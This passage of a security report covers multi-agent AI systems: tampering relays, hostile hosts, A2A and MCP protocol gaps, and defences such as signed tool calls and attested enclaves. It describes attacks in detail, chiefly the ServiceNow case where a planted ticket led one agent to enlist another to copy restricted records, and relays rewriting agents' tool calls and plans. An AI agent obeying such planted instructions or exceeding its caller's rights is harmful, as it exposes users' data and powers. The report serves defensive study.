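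### A language-model agent inside a hostile host

The same analysis applies to an assistant whose host controls everything around its model. The middle column below is inferred from the earlier attacks rather than measured.

| The host controls | What it could do to the travel assistant | Closest tested case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Add a false message from the traveller, or delete her instruction to keep the budget private | Prompt injection |
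| Tools | Return an invented fare, or report a failed payment as successful | Iago attacks |
| Clock | Make an expired offer look valid, or a valid one look expired | Iago attacks |
| Memory | Insert a forged approval, or restore a consent that she has withdrawn | Poisoned memory in *AgentCanary* |
| Restarts | Repeat a negotiation until the assistant concedes something | None with language models |

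An enclave around the model would remove only part of this, since the tools and the clock would still be outside. A language model is also harder to protect against false replies than the programs Checkoway and Shacham studied, because there is no exact test for whether a hotel review is genuine, as there is for whether two blocks of memory overlap.

Restarts matter more when a model's output is partly random. Even if the assistant rarely reveals the traveller's price ceiling, a host can rerun the same negotiation until the assistant does. The assistant's memory will then contain only the run the host kept.

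Asking the assistant whether its surroundings seem safe would not help much, because the host also supplies the evidence the assistant would use to answer. In Bottazzi and Park's tests, just telling models that they were in an enclave made them disclose more.

### Relays between agents and their models

A relay between an agent and its model's provider has part of a host's power. Users choose relays for lower prices, a single account for many models, or access in regions that a provider doesn't serve. The relay decrypts each request, reads it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The model's tool calls also pass through the relay before the agent carries them out, so the relay can falsify the agent's own decisions, whereas a relay between two agents can falsify what the peer said.

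*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code into responses, 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted key. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports from the full study that one relay did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests, so a ten-request test would have cleared it. Another attacked only sessions that ran without human approval and worked on code written in Rust or Go. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the overall injection rate of 2 per cent doesn't apply to relays in general.

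A relay may also forward traffic to other relays that the user never chose. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys, and other people's relay chains used them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, of which 401 were running commands without asking for approval.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues reported more reassuring results in *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026). They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests. If the responses were independent, the rate of detectable injections was probably below 0.09 per cent. But that limit applies to responses, and the test provides much weaker evidence about how many relays are dishonest. If 2 per cent of all relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. Finding none in 20 is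 compatible with a true share of up to about 14 per cent. The requests also contained no secrets and the researchers ran no tools, so the test could have missed a relay that injects code only in valuable sessions.

Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The records don't show whether the relay, a format conversion or the model was responsible. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the model's context or simply inflated the count.

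Nine relays, seven of them among the ten cheapest, differed in accuracy from the official model. They may have substituted another model, but changed settings or instructions could have the same effect. Partial substitution is hard to detect. When the researchers simulated replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, their test detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. A relay could therefore send some requests to a model less resistant to prompt injection without the user noticing, though nobody has shown that one did.

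Two other studies deliberately altered responses to see what agents would do. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, prepared 400 malicious alterations for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added protection, none of the four agents resisted any of the four types of alteration, which ranged from crude replacement to subtle rewriting. A list of permitted commands and a review by another language model both helped, but neither stopped the attacks completely. Crosley reports that a rule in the earlier relay study had a similar weakness. The rule blocked downloads and installations outside an approved list. It stopped every ordinary attack in synthetic tests, but none by an attacker who knew the rule.

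Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, had a relay insert security weaknesses into code written by five models. In 60 runs on bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, 69.0 per cent of the altered patches failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5 per cent of honest ones. Only 51.7 per cent of the altered patches passed the public tests, although the paper's introduction describes those tests as still passing. Between 20.7 and 51.7 per cent of the altered patches must therefore have passed the public tests and failed the hidden one. The result was clearer on a larger set of programming exercises, where 99.7 per cent of the altered solutions that passed their public tests contained the weakness.

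Luo and colleagues also tested relay tampering on the AgentDojo benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6. The attack succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time with no defence and 50.1 per cent with CaMeL, the system that makes a model write its plan before reading outside data. Many attacks probably still succeeded because CaMeL trusts the plan, and the relay can rewrite it on its way back from the model. Any firewall that reaches its own models through the relay should have the same weakness. The relay could change an abstraction model's output or reverse a reviewer's verdict, and the rest of the firewall would act on the false result.

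### What each defence takes away from the surrounding system

| Defence | Power it removes | Power that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures by the model's provider | Altering or replaying tool calls unnoticed | Reading, withholding |
| Attested enclave | Reading and altering the protected program | False replies, rewinding saved memory, withholding, seeing sizes and timing |
| Counter held outside the host | Rewinding, and running copies that pass as one agent | Reading, altering, withholding |
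| Independent channel | Lying unnoticed about whatever the channel covers | Everything the channel doesn't cover |

Luo and colleagues' defence, sign-c, uses signatures. For each response, software on the provider's side signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the tool calls in the response. The function κ puts them into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by the relay doesn't matter, and H is a hash. A small program beside the agent recomputes b and blocks the tool calls if anything differs. The relay can't reuse an old response, because the session and turn would be wrong. It can't quietly remove the signature either, provided that the agent knows in advance to expect one. Its only remaining move against the tool calls is to refuse to forward them, which the user will notice.

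In tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time. The signature doesn't cover the model's ordinary prose, so a relay could still show the traveller a false price in text unless she also uses the system's optional encryption. The provider has to take part, and Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Signatures also give little protection against a full host, which can alter the program that checks them, or falsify a tool's result before the agent sends it to the model, so that the provider signs a response based on false data.

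In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use attestation to protect a relay's traffic from the relay's operator, without the provider's help. Only the 851 lines of code that carry the traffic run inside an enclave. The agent's side checks the attestation before it sends anything, and the enclave forwards each message unchanged to one of a few fixed destinations. The operator still handles accounts and billing but sees the messages only in encrypted form. The design blocked all four kinds of relay attack that Xie and colleagues tried, and added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request.

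The operator can still refuse service, choose which account to use, and observe the size and timing of messages, which are sometimes enough to reconstruct text. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks. Their prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so an operator who rents the machine can't tap its memory, but Amazon could.

Attestation proves which code is running, but it doesn't prove that the memory the host has loaded is the latest version, since an old copy is just as authentic. A counter can solve this if someone other than the host holds it, such as the traveller's phone:

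1. The assistant asks the phone to advance the counter from n to n + 1 before it answers a question about the budget.
2. It saves its memory with the new number and then sends the answer.
3. After a restart, it sends the phone a nonce, as in attestation, and receives the current count, signed together with the nonce.
4. It refuses to load any memory with a lower count.

The counter also limits copying, because only one copy can claim the next number. The assistant itself must run in an enclave, or the host could remove the check. Xie and colleagues' relay keeps nothing between requests, so there is nothing to rewind, but an assistant that has to remember earlier conversations can't avoid the problem this way.

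The other defences often need an independent channel to get started. In sign-c, the agent must obtain the provider's verification key directly from the provider or with the installed software, because a relay that delivered the key could substitute its own. Wu and colleagues found the extra tokens by sending the same requests to the official service. A banking app on the traveller's phone can show her the payee and the amount before she approves a payment. Two sources are independent only if the host doesn't control the route to both. For example, a host that supplies all of an assistant's web pages can make two travel sites show the same false price.

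No defence can force the host to keep the assistant running or deliver its messages, so the assistant's owner has to decide in advance what should happen if those messages stop. The bank could make a payment credential expire unless the traveller renews it from her phone, and a hotel reservation could lapse without a charge. The host could then stop the trip from being booked, but it couldn't spend her money by cutting her off.

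## What deployed protocols and reported breaches show

Agents that belong to different companies need a shared protocol for finding and addressing each other, and Agent2Agent (A2A) has become the most widely adopted. *A2A protocol*, a technical guide from the software vendor Tyk, reports that the Linux Foundation has hosted A2A since June 2025 and that version 1.0 appeared in 2026. A2A standardises how agents exchange requests and results, but it leaves most of the defences described so far to the companies that use it.

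### Cards, messages and tasks

An agent card is a file that describes an agent to possible clients. A company publishes it at a standard address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, accepted formats and network addresses. The fields for login instructions and a digital signature are optional.

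A message is one turn in a conversation. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* explains that the remote agent can answer a message directly or open a task, a piece of work whose status the client can follow. A task can produce artifacts, which are finished results such as a report or a price quotation.

Suppose the traveller's assistant wants a step-free hotel room in Berlin from 15 to 18 March.

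1. The assistant downloads the travel company's agent card and finds a skill for hotel bookings.
2. It picks the first network interface on the card that it supports. If it supports none of them, it stops.
3. It obtains a credential, such as an access token, through an ordinary web login system outside A2A.
4. It sends a message with the dates, the city and the words "step-free room", along with the credential and the protocol version. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that if a client omits the version, the server assumes the older version 0.3.
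5. The company's agent checks the credential, opens a task and returns the task's identifier.
6. It searches for rooms with its own tools, while the assistant sees only that the task is in progress.
7. It attaches an offer to the task as an artifact and marks the task complete.

A2A does not limit what the assistant writes in step 4. If the assistant adds the traveller's diagnosis, the protocol delivers it. An abstraction firewall therefore has to act before step 4, and a converter has to act on the offer in step 7.

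The card needs a filter too, because it contains free text from a stranger. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference presentation, identifies a weakness, which it calls a backdoor, in systems that copy this text into the instructions of the agent that delegates the work. A malicious company could influence the assistant before the two agents had exchanged a message.

### What the protocol requires

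Technical standards use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. Lotfi and Karim found that A2A expresses its security controls mainly as SHOULD and MAY, but some are requirements. An early version, from 2025, of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already required the server to authenticate every request. Google Cloud's reference for agent cards requires encrypted web addresses in production.

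| Matter | What the protocol fixes | What implementers decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent card | Its required fields and their format | Whether the claimed skills are real |
| Card signature | The format of a signature | Whether to sign, whether to check, and whose keys to trust |
| Caller's identity | The server authenticates each request | The login method |
| Permission | The server applies its own policy | The policy |
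| Replay of stolen credentials | | Whether a credential works only for its owner |
| Delegation through several agents | | Whether the original user's identity travels with the request |
| Conversation history | A shared identifier links related tasks | Who may use that identifier |

*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists card signing among the protocol's main security additions. The company puts the card into a canonical form, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the signature, and then signs it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies a key and gives the web address of a key set, from which the client fetches the key to verify the card. The A2A developer toolkits include code for signing and verifying cards.

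The client also needs its own reason to trust that address. An impostor can write a false card, sign it with a new key and point to a key set on the impostor's own website, and the signature will still verify. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature on the card doesn't authenticate the requests that follow. The signature also doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed. Lotfi and Karim warn that a malicious agent can claim a skill it lacks, receive sensitive work and return an invented result without any protocol-level check detecting it.

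Conversation history has a simpler weakness. A2A links related messages and tasks with a context identifier, but according to Lotfi and Karim, a context has no owner. Any authenticated client that learns the identifier may be able to join the conversation, read its history or add material that affects later tasks. Another customer of the travel company who learned the identifier could see what the traveller's assistant had disclosed. Randomly generated identifiers are hard to guess, but they can leak through logs or relays. The company should check on every request that the caller owns the context.

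The operator of a server that handles several organisations must similarly choose which part of a request identifies the organisation. Version 1.0 allows the web address, the credential or the message body to do this. If the credential belongs to one hotel chain and the body names another, a server that relies on the body could open the wrong chain's records.

### Delegation across several agents

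Suppose the travel company's agent passes the request to a hotel's agent, which asks a taxi firm for a vehicle with a ramp. The taxi firm knows only its immediate caller, so it can't tell whether the traveller authorised this. If the agents pass along a reusable token, the hotel's agent could later present it elsewhere as its own.

Official internet standards already address much of this. Lotfi and Karim name three from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards:

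- RFC 8693 lets an agent exchange its token for a new one that records on whose behalf it acts. The taxi firm could then receive a signed statement that the hotel's agent acts for the traveller.
- RFC 8707 ties a token to a named recipient. A token for the hotel would not work at the travel company.
- RFC 9449 ties a token to a secret key that its holder keeps. With each request, the holder signs a fresh proof that it has the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

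These standards set concrete requirements, but A2A makes adopting them optional. An assistant can't assume that an unfamiliar company's agent supports them, and if even one agent in the chain doesn't, the record of who made the request is lost. The assistant can refuse to deal with agents that don't support the standards, but it will then have fewer partners.

The standards also cover only identity and authority. With a perfect chain of tokens, the taxi firm could verify that the traveller approved a booking, but not that she agreed to tell the firm why she needs a ramp.

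### Hidden internal state

A2A deliberately keeps each agent's internals out of the exchange. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* lists among its goals that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools", a principle it calls opaque execution.

Opaque execution means the travel company doesn't have to reveal its suppliers, its lowest acceptable price or its model's instructions. It also benefits the traveller, because no step in the protocol requires her medical record or the assistant's working notes. Companies can change their models without telling their partners, and they avoid the dangers of latent handoffs because the agents exchange messages, files and structured data.

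But opaque execution isn't a confidentiality guarantee, because the assistant can still write part of its memory into a message.

It also prevents the assistant from inspecting the company's agent, so the assistant can't see whether that agent has kept a copy of the request, forwarded it to an advertiser or read a planted instruction in a hotel review. If something goes wrong, each side has only its own records. A company could give better evidence without exposing its agent's memory, for instance through attestation of the software that handles customer data.

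### Where Agent2Agent meets the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a hotel search, and runs them at the request of an agent's software. In step 6 of the travel example, the company's agent would typically receive the request over A2A and search for rooms over MCP.

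Mohiuddin (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, writes that the agent's software trusts the MCP server to keep each tool within its proper limits. The server trusts that the values it receives come from an authorised agent and that somebody has vetted them. Both assumptions often fail because a language model chooses the values, and text from elsewhere can influence the model.

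Where A2A and MCP meet, an outsider's words can become a trusted program's input. Even if the travel company correctly authenticates the assistant over A2A, and the hotel-search server correctly authenticates the company's agent over MCP, neither check identifies which values came from the assistant. The company's agent can then become a confused deputy. Lotfi and Karim therefore argue that researchers should analyse the two protocols as a single security surface.

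*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that the MCP specification makes many rules optional so that different agents can use it, which leads to developer toolkits that are easy to misuse. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses to inject prompts silently or disrupt a service.

A large revision of MCP, due on 28 July 2026, was meant to remove some older problems. Before the revision's release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri wrote in *The New MCP Specification* that it would make the protocol stateless, meaning the protocol would no longer maintain a session between agent and server. Attackers would then have no protocol session to hijack. But applications still need to remember what a user was doing, and their developers now have to protect that information themselves.

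### One ServiceNow agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had shown in a test that this feature could be used against its users. AppOmni published his account.

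1. Costello created a user who could submit help-desk tickets but could not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket with a planted instruction to copy in the contents of a ticket the user couldn't open, with help from other agents if necessary.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it.
3. That agent couldn't carry out the instruction alone, so the platform found another agent that could read and edit records.
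4. The second agent copied the restricted text into the first ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records and to give administrator rights to a user.

The attack worked because the agents acted with the rights of the administrator who started them, even though the instruction came from someone with far fewer rights. David C's rule would have prevented it by reducing the agents' privileges to those of the ticket's author as soon as they read the ticket. Copying the restricted text also broke the audience rule for shared memory, because it gave the text a new reader.

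ServiceNow's defaults also helped the attack by putting agents published to the same channel into one team and making them discoverable to each other, often without the customer realising. But the attack still required tools that could act without approval. If the record-editing tool had run in supervised mode, the administrator would have seen the proposed copy and could have stopped it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello argued that customers should have to opt in. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix would be to put a person in the loop, which would undercut the automation. In his post, he suggests a partial alternative of dividing the agents into small teams, so that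 an agent that reads outside text can't call one with powerful tools.

ServiceNow has a point, since each component worked as designed and customers can change the settings. But discovery was on by default, and customers can't manage a risk they don't know about. *Delegation Without Trust* found the same pattern in popular agent frameworks, most of which shipped without confinement.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that detects such attacks on ServiceNow agents (AppOmni, 2025). This is a reason to be careful with its claims about how serious the risk is, but hardly a reason to doubt that the attack worked, because ServiceNow acknowledged the behaviour. Costello chose the agents, permissions and users for his tests, so the tests don't show how many customers have a vulnerable combination.

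### The Mohiuddin findings

In October 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

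Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets someone make a server fetch an address they couldn't reach themselves. Suppose a hotel tool downloads photographs from whatever web address the agent supplies. If the address leads to a machine on the travel company's private network, the server can reach that machine because the server is already inside the network. Checking the address once isn't enough, since a permitted website can redirect the server to a forbidden address.

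Google's case is the best documented. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that Google's MCP Toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated it 8.0 out of 10, and NVD staff had not added their own rating. The technical code behind Google's score marks exploitation as "unreported", meaning Google knew of no public attack code or attempts to use the flaw. Google fixed it by restricting which addresses the software may contact, and credited Mohiuddin.

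The evidence for the other four cases comes mainly from Mohiuddin. He wrote that JPMorgan's server had one document-fetching tool that checked addresses against an approved list and another that fetched from any address. JPMorgan had adapted the code from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. He also reported that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved security findings.

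Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. The five fixes support him, because they came from very different organisations. They don't show how common the mistake is, because that depends on how many servers were examined to find the five flawed ones.

His larger claim is that defences that examine one protocol at a time would miss what he calls protocol pivoting, in which an attack moves from one protocol to another. A planted instruction reaches an agent, which uses an MCP tool on an internal service and then delegates a task to a second agent over A2A. The second agent inherits the first agent's trust and deals with an outside service on the first agent's behalf.

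Researchers disagree about whether this is a new class of attack. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, quotes Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who regards it as a form of prompt injection. The report also describes a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7. The flaw was rated only 2.7 out of 10 and was fixed in September.

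Vervier is right that the first step is ordinary prompt injection. The later steps are familiar too. Server-side request forgery is an old flaw in web software, and an agent that passes planted text on as a trusted task commits what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. Mohiuddin's term is still useful in practice, because the team responsible for each protocol may assume that the other team has checked the request.

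The evidence for the whole chain is also weaker than the evidence for its parts. Mohiuddin's June draft describes protocol pivoting but leaves further analysis for later, and it reports tests of his scanning tool only on servers built for the purpose. A French article, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, reports that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. Google's official record describes only a single program that followed redirects it should have refused. A public recording of one request crossing both protocols would do more to show whether the whole chain works than further examples of the redirect flaw.

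The draft's recommendations are sensible whatever the attack is called. A server must check the actual network address when it connects, repeat the check after every redirect, and treat every value from an agent as untrusted. The operating system should separately restrict which machines the server can contact. But the document is only an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF hosts for up to six months and that others may cite only as work in progress, so it isn't official guidance.

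### From single cases to rates

Researchers found the ServiceNow and Google problems before any known attack, but Lotfi and Karim describe a case with victims. An email tool for agents called postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases. The next release added one line of code that sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing email, and that release reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

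| Case | Route | Access gained | Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ServiceNow | An instruction in a ticket led one agent to enlist another | Restricted records, outgoing email, administrator rights | Costello's tests; ServiceNow acknowledged the behaviour | New documentation and emails to customers; feature left on |
| Google MCP Toolbox | The server followed a redirect | Requests to internal machines | Official vulnerability record | Fixed |
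| Four other organisations | Unchecked addresses or endpoints | Requests to unintended destinations | Mainly Mohiuddin's account | Fixed, by his account |
| postmark-mcp | A malicious update to a trusted tool | Copies of outgoing emails | Reported harm to users | Removed |

The attack in the postmark-mcp case did not require deceiving a language model. Even if the agent chose the right recipient and removed every unneeded detail, the email could still leak because the tool copied it afterwards. A firewall between the agent and its peer would not have detected the copy. Limiting which machines the tool could contact might have blocked it, if the copy went to a separate server.

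Case reports can't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely count the ones that fail. They also concentrate on well-known products that they can test. Lotfi and Karim cite 99 MCP-related vulnerabilities reported in 2025. That number depends on how many people were looking as well as how many flaws existed, and it doesn't measure harm, because a vulnerability may never be exploited.

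Reports may also miss a large share of incidents, since companies have little reason to publicise their own. Outsiders can rarely check, because they can't see most A2A traffic. Lumar's *A2A agent card* says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google platforms use the protocol, but that Lumar found no verified company that publishes an agent card on the open web.

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in early 2026, offers a rare public view of agents writing to each other, but it is a poor guide to the travel case. A post doesn't show whether the agent chose the words or a person dictated them, and an agent chatting in public usually isn't negotiating with someone else's money. Counting suspicious posts also wouldn't show how many readers obeyed them. In several other incidents in 2026, agents under test exchanged messages through systems not meant for that purpose.

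Laboratory tests, by contrast, produce rates with a known denominator. But in a test such as *ConVerse* the attacker is always present, so estimating a real-world rate from it also requires knowing how often peers attack.

The two kinds of evidence agree most closely on how failures happen. The ServiceNow agents failed in a commercial product in much the same way as the agents Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, so the laboratory result is less likely to have come from an artificial test set-up.

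The case reports differ most from *MAGPIE* and *AgentLeak* on ordinary oversharing, which was common in both papers but is absent from the reports. Vulnerability databases record software defects, but an assistant that gives a hotel more medical detail than the hotel needs may be running as its developers intended. To measure such leaks in real use, companies would have to sample their agents' messages and compare them with what each task required.
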